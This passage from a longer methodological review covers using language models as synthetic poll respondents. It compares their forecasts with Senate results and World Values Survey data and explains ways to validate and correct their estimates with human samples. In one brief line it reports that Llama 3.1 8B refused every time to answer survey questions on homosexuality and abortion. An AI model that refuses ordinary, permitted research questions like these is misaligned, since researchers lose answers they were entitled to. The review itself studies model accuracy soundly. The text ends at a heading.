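The November 2026 midterm elections allowed a test on results that could not have been in any model's training data. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive Senate races and fixed their forecasts five weeks before the vote. They started from a table that divided the American population into 21 million cells, each for a particular kind of person. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party, then drew 1,000 simulated people per state from it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then gave the probability that each person would vote for each party's candidate.

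The researchers compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day. They scored both on the margin, the gap between the Democratic and Republican shares of the two-party vote. Errors in the margin are twice as large as errors in a candidate's share. For example, if a forecast has the Democrat losing 48% to 52% and the Democrat wins 52% to 48%, the forecast is off by 8 points on the margin and 4 points on each candidate's share.

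| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing this average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row is the square root of the difference between the mean squared error and the squared average error. For the synthetic forecasts, 8.3² − 5.7² is about 36, and its square root is 6.0. The same calculation gives 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in mean squared error between the two methods comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger lean towards the Republicans, and the rest comes from their lower accuracy in predicting which states would be closer than others.

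This lean is the opposite of what one would expect if the model's own left-of-centre views had influenced its estimates. During the 2024 presidential campaign, by contrast, models overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris. A more likely explanation is that the forecasts stayed too close to the previous election. The researchers had adjusted their table to a year in which Trump won, and the errors were largest for young people, independents who lean towards neither party and people who did not vote in 2024. A person's past vote helps the model least with these groups.

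Keeter (2026) found in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that polls before the election were right about its direction but also generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The synthetic forecasts thus did worse than polls that had a noticeable error themselves. The same gap would be less unfavourable to the synthetic method in a year of unusually accurate polls.

Fourteen races, however, are too few for a difference of one correctly called winner to mean anything. They are also less informative than they look because a national swing towards one party affects all of them at once. In a year with a swing towards the Republicans, a method that leans Republican could have beaten the polls. The researchers used preliminary returns from two days after the election, which late-counted votes could change slightly.

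Polling averages are also a demanding standard because they combine several surveys and are usually more accurate than a single poll. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in a candidate's share, and a campaign that can afford only one small survey might not do much better. But the synthetic forecasts themselves used Pew's survey figures for party identification and the 2024 results, so some of their accuracy must come from these data. Finding out how much GPT-6 Sol added would require comparing them with a forecast based only on the 2024 results and the change in party identification.

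The differences between demographic groups of simulated voters were mostly in the right direction but too small. They had a correlation of 0.79 with the differences in the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation is therefore useful for identifying which groups favour a candidate more than others, but poor at estimating by how much.

Verasight's researchers consider elections arguably the best case for synthetic samples, since voting follows party closely and models are trained on a great deal of text about it. If that is right, accuracy on most policy questions should be lower than in this test. However, Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that surveys measure attitudes well but have always struggled to predict who will vote, because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. An election forecast has to estimate turnout as well as opinion, and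 turnout is often lower and harder to predict in midterms. Some of the error in the Senate forecasts may therefore come from misjudging who would vote, which wouldn't affect a question about what all adults think.

Another test from the same project may help to settle this. Before the 2026 Cooperative Election Study was published, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol answer several questions from it. Gong and colleagues used the same survey programme. Once the human answers are available, they will show how well the same system estimates opinion on issues, without having to predict turnout.

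### Favourable results and the sellers' reply

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, describes a more encouraging result. Research led by the London School of Economics and New York University, which unlike Verasight are not survey businesses, compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services. The platform's results closely matched those of the human panels, whose data came from 7,755 participants in the United Kingdom.

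The comparison shows that the platform could stand in for an online panel, but not that it measures public opinion accurately. Many online panels are opt-in, meaning people sign up themselves instead of being picked at random. Dimock notes that numerous studies have found fake respondents in such surveys, some run by AI and others people who answer carelessly for money. These respondents distort results most for young people and Hispanic adults. If a panel is 6 points off in these groups, a synthetic sample that matches it perfectly is also 6 points off.

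The same problem can make a model look worse than it is, because when a simulation and an opt-in panel disagree about young people, the panel may be wrong. Election results and surveys with random samples are therefore especially valuable as benchmarks. The problem is also a reason not to put too much weight on a single small group in any one comparison, including Verasight's.

Sellers of synthetic respondents object that tests of simulations based on a few facts, such as age, race and party, show little about what a simulation built on richer data could do. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* attributes the accuracy of simulated people to the data behind them, not to AI in general. The company builds its digital twins from records of real people's behaviour and reports an average error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. It puts the error of opt-in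 panels at 5 to 6 points.

The objection is reasonable in principle. Two conservatives of the same age and income can hold different views on zoning, and a record of what they read or buy might help tell them apart. But StatSocial's figure doesn't resolve the criticism. It compares the twins with published results, some of which may have been in the underlying model's training data. An average error in percentage points also depends on which questions are included. If 5% of adults do something and the estimate is 8%, the error is only 3 points, although the estimate is 60% too high. A set of questions about uncommon behaviour can therefore have a low average error even if the estimates are poor.

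Academic research on digital twins gives some support to the sellers, but on a different measure. This measure, relative accuracy, divides a twin's score by the score of real people who answer the same questions again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two earlier projects. One built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. The other used over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people. Its twins gave the right answer to new questions 72% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 88%.

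These scores concern individuals and don't measure how accurate the group percentages are. Twins that answer a yes/no question correctly for 72% of people could miss the group percentage by 0 to 28 points, depending on how much their errors cancel. In Morris's data on Trump, the errors mostly cancelled. The model counted about 20% of those who disapproved of Trump as supporters and made the opposite mistake about as often, but its national approval rating was only 3 points off. Individual accuracy, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether a seller's polls are accurate.

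Giving a model more information doesn't always make it more accurate. When Morris added 50 real people and their answers to the prompt, the best model's average error rose from 4 to 6 points. Pew's digital twins drew on profiles of respondents and still did poorly. Neither test used behavioural records like those StatSocial describes, so the claim that such data improve accuracy remains open. A company could support the claim by publishing forecasts of new polls before anyone conducts them, as Verasight did for the Senate races.

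Readers can't always tell whether a poll's answers came from people or from a simulation. *AI polls are fake polls* criticises the news outlet Axios for a March 2026 story that used findings from the simulation company Aaru to report how many people trust their own doctors and nurses. The headline result, that a majority do, may well be true. But readers who think the public was surveyed will give simulated results on surprising questions more weight than the tests so far justify.

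### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that are no longer among the best. Gong and colleagues, like Morris, relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that OpenAI has followed with several stronger generations. Verasight used a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, for the Senate races, but OpenAI's Astra models are more capable. Gong and colleagues, Pew and Verasight all collected their estimates before November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

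Morris found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were both less accurate than GPT-4o-mini at simulating his 1,500 respondents, although they were stronger on most other tasks. Perhaps a more capable model is better at working out the most typical answer for each description, which makes the simulated public too uniform. If so, the result may not apply when a model is asked to estimate the distribution of a group's answers directly. Bang and colleagues later asked Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models for such estimates, but on new polls even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents.

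Newer models also make it harder to follow opinion over time. Verasight cites a 2024 study in which Bisbee and colleagues gave the same prompt to the same model over three months and got different results. Suppose a synthetic poll shows a president's approval at 42% in June and 38% in September. The public may have changed its mind, or the company that runs the model may have updated it. Pollsters who interview people can also change methods between surveys, but they usually know when they have. A user of a commercial model can guard against this by rerunning the June questions on the September version, as long as the prompt states the date and the model takes it into account.

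## Cultural values compared with the World Values Survey

When a prompt names a country, recent models estimate its people's basic values fairly accurately but estimate changes in those values poorly. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with the World Values Survey, which has reached over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the survey's seventh and latest complete wave included interviews with 93,728 people in 64 countries, mostly between 2017 and 2022.

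### The cultural map

Researchers often summarise a country's answers as a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and reflects the importance of religion, obedience and national pride. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise tolerance, trust in others and political participation. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map, including happiness, the importance of God, and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.

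Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, computed a simple version of this map. They split the ten indicators into thirteen components, eight for the first axis and five for the second. For each component they took a country's average answer x, subtracted the average μ of all respondents, and divided by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A component's sign is reversed where a high answer indicates traditional or survival values. A country's position on an axis is the average of its components. On the question of how justifiable homosexuality is, for example, μ is 3.58 on a ten-point scale and σ is 3.21, so a country that averages 6.79 scores 1 on this component. The axis has five components, so this score moves the country 0.2 units towards self-expression. Most countries lie within 0.7 units of the centre on each axis, and countries are on average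 0.40 units from the centre.

### Naming the country

Early studies mainly measured whose values a model expresses when the prompt mentions no country. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak those languages.

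Asking how someone from a particular country would respond brought the model's answers closer to that country's, but the shift sometimes reflected a stereotype. About 31% of Russians considered sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% acceptable. When asked how Russians would respond, the model assigned a probability of 74% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". Durmus and colleagues took the model's figures from its option probabilities, which tend to be overconfident.

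Daryani and colleagues instead asked distribution questions and used much newer models. They selected 40 countries that the survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. Each model estimated the answers of "a population of adults", adults in a named country, and adults in that country in a given survey year. The researchers averaged ten replies to each question.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
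| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from latest survey, no country named | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Average distance from latest survey, country named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average shift towards self-expression | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Average age of the closest survey, relative to the latest | 4.5 years | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Share of change captured where the trend was clear | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
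| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Naming the country reduced the error by between about 60% and 70%. That comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of about 0.40, which is lower than any model's error when no country was named. Gemini's error with the country named was about 62% lower than that baseline and Qwen's was 40% lower, so the models had clearly learned a good deal about how countries differ.

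This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work for cultural values, a subject Amin and colleagues were cautious about. But the study didn't ask people to make the same estimates, so it doesn't show that models make them better than people do. Reusing the previous survey would also often have been about as accurate as using Gemini. In six countries whose values reversed direction, the position moved by an average of about 0.15 units between the surveys around the reversal.

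The map can also hide a model's errors on individual questions, because those errors can cancel out. Averaged over all countries and years, the models put the justifiability of abortion at 4.14 out of 10, while the survey's pooled average was 3.23. They also estimated that 35% of people would name independence as an especially important quality for children, compared with 50% in the survey. The first error moves countries about 0.04 units towards secular values, and the second moves them back by almost the same amount. The comparison is rough because the pooled averages weight countries by their number of respondents, but it suggests that a model can place a country well and still be 15 percentage points off on a single question.

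Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression. Acceptance of homosexuality probably contributed, since the models' estimates averaged 4.32, compared with 3.58 in the survey. A general liberal lean would also make countries look too secular, but only Qwen's estimates erred that way. The other three models placed countries slightly too far towards tradition.

The models generally did not make countries look too alike. In five of the eight comparisons, the spread of their estimates did not differ significantly from the spread in the survey. Claude's estimates had only 65% of the survey's spread on the traditional–secular axis and slightly too little spread on the self-expression axis, where Qwen's had 77% of the survey's spread.

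### Change over time

For each country, Daryani and colleagues looked for the past survey that best matched a model's estimate when the prompt gave no year. On average this survey was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, which they interpret as a lag. This is weaker evidence of a lag than it appears, because an estimate can match an older survey but never a future one, so even random error makes the average lag positive. Judging by the survey dates, picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about eight years, not far above Claude's seven.

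If the models' estimates really lagged behind, they should also place countries too close to the survival end, because countries have generally moved towards self-expression. Three models erred in the other direction. The figures show that the models, especially Claude and GPT-5.5, barely distinguish a country's present from its recent past, but they don't establish that the models describe the past.

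The more informative tests measured change directly, using prompts that named both the country and the year. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, had moved steadily in one direction. If the survey showed one of these countries moving 0.30 units, Claude's estimates would typically move about 0.14 and Qwen's about 0.20. In four countries that had hardly changed, all four models showed more movement than the survey did, though four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

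Models usually got the broad direction of change right, with estimates for 83% to 92% of countries moving within 90 degrees of the real direction. That is easy to achieve, since nearly every country in the sample became more secular and self-expressive. To test whether the models had learned when each country changed, the researchers compared each estimated step with the real step over the same years and with real steps from other years. Gemini's steps matched the correct years better, Claude's did so only barely, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's showed no clear difference. When the researchers left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's steps still matched the correct years better.

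The hardest test was reproducing reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, which each moved in one direction and then largely turned back. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. Seven of 24 attempts had a sharp enough turn, but only four of those also covered enough distance. Random steps would have produced about eight sharp turns, because a third of randomly chosen angles are at least 120 degrees. Three of the seven turns were for Japan, so some models may have learned about that reversal, but the overall result gives little sign that they learned about the others.

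These models are therefore somewhat useful for comparing countries today, but not for studying how a country has changed. A model could show a steady rise in tolerance in a country where tolerance had begun to fall.

### Forecasting a country's answers or playing its people

The wording of the request also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. The researchers told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as if it came from there, or asked it how someone from there would answer. For each wording, they measured how much closer the model's answers were to the country's real answers than its default answers in English were.

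| Improvement over the default, in points out of 100 | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the models and made no difference for Claude. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, so its figure is less certain. Forecasting's advantage may be larger than these results show, because even the forecasting prompt ended with an instruction to pick the option closest to "your view" if unsure.

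After forecasting, the gap was still 27 to 29 points, but much of it comes from the experiment's design. The models had to choose one answer, which the researchers compared with the whole distribution of human answers. If a country splits 60% to 40%, even the best single choice is 40 points off. The experiment is good evidence about how to phrase a request, but it doesn't measure how accurately these models would estimate percentages.

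The gains were largest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust in institutions and exaggerated India's. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models pick up widely recognised differences, such as Jordan being more religious than Britain, more easily than those that require detailed knowledge of institutions. The cultural map relies heavily on questions about religion and sexual morality and includes none about trust in government or support for democracy. Accuracy on the map may therefore overstate how well models estimate a country's values in general.

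Training a model on survey answers is another way to improve its match with a country, but it can make simulated people more alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from fourteen countries, then had them answer as other respondents, given each person's country, sex, age, education and so on. Accuracy rose by roughly 2 to 12 points out of 100. The researchers also measured diversity, the average difference between the answers of two people from different countries. It was 37.9 for the real respondents, between 17.5 and 31.2 for the models before training, and below 11 for every model after training.

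When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, so they had lost the variety of the human answers and did not match the most common one.

Part of this trade-off comes from how Zhang and colleagues score accuracy. They compare one simulated answer with one real one. If 60% of a group answers yes, always predicting yes is right 60% of the time. Predicting yes for a random 60% of people gets the group mean right but matches individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so the score rewards uniform answers. A distribution question avoids this conflict because one reply can contain the whole spread of opinion. The diversity score also mixes differences between countries with differences within them, so its fall doesn't show how much of each the models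 lost.

### Whether scarce text explains the errors

Daryani and colleagues' models were most accurate for Iran, with an average error of 0.09 units, followed by Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and the Philippines. They were least accurate for Thailand (0.40), South Korea (0.35), Japan (0.34), Taiwan (0.31) and Egypt (0.30). The amount of training text does not easily explain this ranking. The web contains far more Japanese than Kyrgyz, and Daryani and colleagues note that most of these East Asian countries have languages with plenty of online text. The ranking also differs from that in the study of equality between countries, where older models did worst on the Middle East.

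For some countries, the models seem to have stayed near their default answer, the one they gave for an unnamed population. When the prompt named Taiwan, Qwen's estimate moved only 0.05 units from its default, although it was 0.32 units from the survey result. Claude's estimate for Thailand also stayed fairly close to its default. This doesn't explain why the models failed to adjust. Staying near the default also isn't always a mistake, since the estimates for Uruguay and Argentina moved little and neither was among the five worst.

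Other evidence still points to data scarcity. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kazemi and colleagues in which GPT-4o reflected a society's values better when more digital text existed in that society's main language. Error rates were up to five times higher for languages with little text. The two findings can both be right, because Daryani and colleagues included only countries with at least three surveys. Their sample can't show what happens for a country that nobody has surveyed, where the long-tail problem should be worst.

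Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, an Arabic model, on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Its forecasts were 2.2 points further from the real answers than its default, while all four general models improved on theirs by 3.6 to 12.1 points. The test doesn't settle whether training on more Arabic text helps, because Jais has only 8 billion parameters and its small size could outweigh any benefit.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examined what three open models had learned about countries by comparing their internal states with and without a country named in the prompt. A model's internal state is the long lists of numbers it computes from a prompt and uses to produce the next word. The prompts were questions about everyday behaviour in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a gift at once. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, which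 suggests that their default is something like an American setting. In the newer models that Daryani and colleagues studied, however, at least one other country was closer to the default than the United States, so the default may not be specifically American in every model.

Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to have similar internal states in the models. Across the 43 countries with survey data, the correlation between distance in survey answers and distance in internal states was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 3.5 27B. These correlations are modest, and since neighbouring countries often resemble each other, part of the correlation could come from the models having learned geography.

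A second experiment by Arif and colleagues shows that a model can have the right information and not use it. When told only the country, the models chose the locally accepted one of two courses of action 76% to 87% of the time. When the prompt also contained a false statement about local custom, they did so 29% to 44% of the time. The researchers then blocked the false statement from influencing the later steps of Gemma's computation. The share of Gemma's written advice that fitted local custom rose from 14% to 67%, almost the same as when the prompt left out the statement.

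This is a clear case of processing bias, because the model's information about the country stayed the same throughout. If a user's question contains a mistaken assumption about a country, the answer may repeat it. However, the experiment covered gift customs rather than opinion percentages, and nobody has yet repeated it with questions about the distribution of opinions.

### Problems with the benchmark

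The survey's data are incomplete on some of the most divisive subjects. In nine of Daryani and colleagues' 40 countries, at least one component lacked enough answers in at least one wave. For Egypt, the researchers had to leave out the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. For China, they left out the importance of God, religious faith as a quality for children, and petitions. Researchers also usually drop "don't know" answers and refusals before computing percentages. Respondents may also give interviewers safe answers to sensitive questions. If a model's estimate of trust in the Chinese government is below the survey figure, for example, the comparison can't show whether the model is wrong about Chinese opinion or respondents overstated their trust.

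Models can also refuse sensitive questions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models to answer the ten map questions as "a human being" of no particular country. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion every time. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one of the models that did answer by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between real countries on the paper's differently scaled map. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the variation from wording and chance exceeded the typical difference between models.

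These results cast doubt on claims about which country a model's own values resemble. They matter less for estimates of a named country, where the prompt specifies the target. Daryani and colleagues used only one wording, but they cite Liu and colleagues, who found that rewording a prompt barely changes the answers to distribution questions (correlations above 0.96).

Translation adds some uncertainty. The survey translates its questionnaire into every language spoken as a first language by at least 15% of a country's population, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), and the latest wave has more than 50 language versions. Daryani and colleagues, however, asked all their questions in English. A word such as "obedience" may sound harsher in one language than in another, so a model could correctly predict how Thais would answer the English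 question but mispredict how they answered the Thai one.

The latest American interviews in the comparison date from 2017. If Americans have since moved further towards self-expression, a model that describes them correctly in 2026 will appear biased in that direction. Naming the survey year should remove this effect. Doing so reduced the shift towards self-expression from 0.12 to 0.09 units for Qwen and from 0.09 to 0.07 for GPT-5.5, but slightly increased it for Claude. The survey's age therefore seems to explain little of the bias, unless the models largely ignored the year. That is possible, because they estimated change over time poorly.

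The models may also have been trained on the survey's results. The data are free to access and more than 4,000 publications are based on them, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page, and Durmus and colleagues publicly released their collection of questions and country-level answers. The models' errors about change over time are some evidence against simple recall, since a model that had memorised the tables for every wave would have reproduced the trends and reversals. But a model could still have memorised the latest results, or been trained on one of the many descriptions of where countries lie on the map.

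New interviews will allow a cleaner test of models trained before the results are published. The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, and its European counterpart began interviewing in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. The test will be most informative in countries where opinion has changed sharply since the seventh wave, because a model that only repeats the old figures will be visibly wrong there.

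## Testing and correcting the estimates with human answers

Suppose a model estimates that 66% of a group supports a policy, and nine repeats of the question give answers between 65% and 67%. The answers are consistent, but they could all be biased. If the true share is 50%, all ten are about 16 points too high. Asking other models helps little, because they tend to make the same errors. To find the bias, a researcher needs answers from members of the group.

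According to a research centre's summary, *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr gave people on Prolific the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, and built 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When one prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the average pass rate on checks of consistency between waves was 0.59. A two-stage procedure, which created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the human samples' 0.87. But this procedure improved accuracy only slightly, and average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions.

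The results also depend on how a researcher sets up the simulation. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compares 252 ways of producing the same silicon sample and finds that they vary substantially in how well they match human data. A researcher who tries many versions and keeps the best match needs to test it again on new human answers, because its score is probably due partly to luck.

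### Checks that need few or no human answers

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) propose three inexpensive tests to run before paying for a survey. They tried the tests on 160 claims that fact-checkers might investigate. Models rated how harmful each claim could be to certain groups, answering as a man, as a woman or from a neutral point of view.

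The test of logical consistency relies on the fact that an average of men's and women's opinions must lie between the two. Neumann and colleagues compute the weight on men that the neutral rating implies:

q = (neutral − women) / (men − women)

If the ratings are 3 for men, 5 for women and 5.5 for neutral, q is −0.25, which is impossible for a share. Only 20% of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed. In the rest, the neutral rating was higher or lower than both of the others. Some models may have taken "neutral" to mean impartial instead of average, although the researchers tried four wordings. Distribution questions allow a stricter version of this test. If a model estimates that 60% of men and 70% of women support a policy, its estimate for all adults should be close to 65%.

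Researchers can also repeat the same prompts after the developer updates the model. Between June 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about 2 scale points when it answered as a man. Even its ratings of harmless statements such as "A circle is round" changed slightly. A successful validation therefore applies only to the version tested.

The remaining test compares the estimates with what the researcher already knows. Men and women should not differ over whether "A circle is round" is harmful, but they probably do differ over claims about abortion. All three versions of GPT-3.5 showed a gender gap on the harmless statements, as did Amazon's Titan. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large showed no significant gap on abortion, so no model met both expectations. This free test gave a useful early warning of related errors that Neumann and colleagues found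 when they collected human ratings. GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender gaps on uncontroversial topics, while the other models tended to understate real gaps on divisive ones.

Estimates that pass all three tests can still be wrong, although failing the consistency test does prove that at least one estimate is wrong. A model whose estimates are 15 points too high for every group would pass, because the error doesn't change the gaps between groups or where the average falls between them. The models in this study are also old, and newer ones may pass more often without being accurate.

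### Comparing the model with simple guesses

A model is useful only if it does better than a guess based on existing data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly. The best model matched it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62%. On 16 World Values Survey questions from 63 countries, the table predicted about 39% of answers correctly, and the models predicted 17% to 28%.

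Despite these errors about individuals, the models closely reproduced the overall American distributions when asked for the probability of each answer. They did much worse on differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Small samples inflate such figures, and with about 100 respondents in seven political categories, chance alone would produce around 6%. That is too little to explain the result for banks, but it could explain much of the typical excess on the American questions, which was only 3 to 10 percentage points.

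Chen and colleagues also tested how often a company would pick the wrong group if it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the one that holds an attitude most strongly. It would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. These rates probably overstate the model's error, because a real survey with so few people per group would often pick the wrong one too.

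For group percentages, the obvious baselines are the last poll on the same question and the result for the whole population. In Bang and colleagues' weekly American polls, an earlier poll, typically from 12 days before, was as accurate as interviewing 286 people. The models' own estimates were as accurate as interviewing 18 to 86. When men's and women's opinions were estimated separately, the overall result was also far more accurate than the best model, which only matched interviewing 34 people. A researcher who has such figures should use them instead of the model's unaided estimate. If a model is more accurate than these baselines, it adds information, but its estimate may still be too inaccurate for the decision at hand.

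### Comparing the model with annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a way to decide whether a model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one of them aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats this person if a statistical test shows that

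ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed.

A pass means the model is a reasonable substitute for one more annotator like those in the test. This is a low standard for estimating a group mean, because one person's yes or no is off by 50 percentage points when the group is evenly split. A model can even score better by ignoring a minority, because a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the other annotators more often than a typical member of the group does. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant of the test that accounts for minority opinions. But three annotators may all come from the same side of a divided group, and no analysis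 of their labels would show that the other side is missing.

### Polling the group itself

The most direct way to check a model's estimate is to survey a random sample of the group. If opinion is evenly split, a sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points at 95% confidence. That is usually enough to detect a 16-point error in the estimate, but often not a 5-point one. With 400 people, the margin is about 5 points.

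A researcher can estimate a model's accuracy on a whole subject by putting many questions to a modest number of people and subtracting the sampling error, as Bang and colleagues did for their weekly polls. Suppose that over 20 questions, each answered by 100 people, the average squared gap between the model and the poll is 0.0125. If opinion is evenly split, sampling error accounts for about 0.0025 of this. The model's own mean squared error is then about 0.010, so it is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

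This result applies only to the group and subject tested, so each group that matters to a decision needs its own respondents. A national sample, for example, would not have shown how poorly Verasight's strong system described each party.

### Correcting an estimate with a small sample

Researchers can use human answers to correct a model's estimates as well as to decide whether to accept the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) contrasts two approaches. In one, researchers validate a model in a related setting and then treat its answers as if they came from people. In the other, called statistical calibration, they combine a human sample with a usually larger set of model predictions.

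Prediction-powered inference is a form of statistical calibration. The researcher needs profiles of N people who represent the group, for instance from a census, and real answers from a smaller random sample of n people. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both sets. If m is a prediction and Y a real answer, then

corrected estimate = average of m over the N profiles + average of (Y − m) over the n respondents

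Suppose the model's average prediction over 10,000 profiles is 66% yes. For 400 people who also answered the question, its average prediction is 65%, but 50% said yes. The corrected estimate is 66% + (50% − 65%) = 51%.

The model's bias cancels because it appears in both parts. If predictions are 15 points too high on average, the first part is 15 points too high and the second part subtracts 15 points. As Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, this works however biased the model is. The result differs from the plain poll figure of 50% because the model predicted 1 point less support among the 400 respondents than in the population. This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few supporters, and the corrected estimate adjusts for that.

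The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(m)/N + Var(Y − m)/n

With many profiles, the first term is close to zero, so the precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If R is the correlation between predictions and real answers, and the predictions are on the right scale, a share 1 − R² of the variation in the answers remains unexplained. The n answers then give the same precision as n/(1 − R²) answers would without the predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 answers are equivalent to 400/0.75, or about 533, which narrows the margin of error from 4.9 to 4.2 points.

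A model can estimate the group mean perfectly and still not improve the poll estimate through this correction. If it predicts 50% for every person, the correction returns the poll result unchanged. The other way of combining a model with a poll, which treats the model as a certain number of extra respondents, does benefit from an accurate group estimate, but it leaves some of the model's bias in the result.

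In practice, a correlation of 0.5 is optimistic. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and an American health survey, with profiles from a much larger Census Bureau survey. For averages, predictions from conventional machine learning increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%. Language models gave smaller gains, and gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health outcomes.

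Sharp division within a group magnifies the error of an uncorrected estimate, but it can also make this method much more helpful. If 90% of one half of a group and 10% of the other support a policy, knowing which half a person belongs to is enough to predict answers with a correlation of 0.8. With predictions that accurate, 400 human answers give an estimate about as precise as 1,100 would alone. But if the researcher already knows which half each person belongs to, ordinary survey weighting gives the same gain without a model.

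The correction also depends on a sound human sample. If the 400 respondents are volunteers who are 6 points less supportive than similar people in the group, the corrected estimate will be 6 points too low.

### How much correction helps in practice

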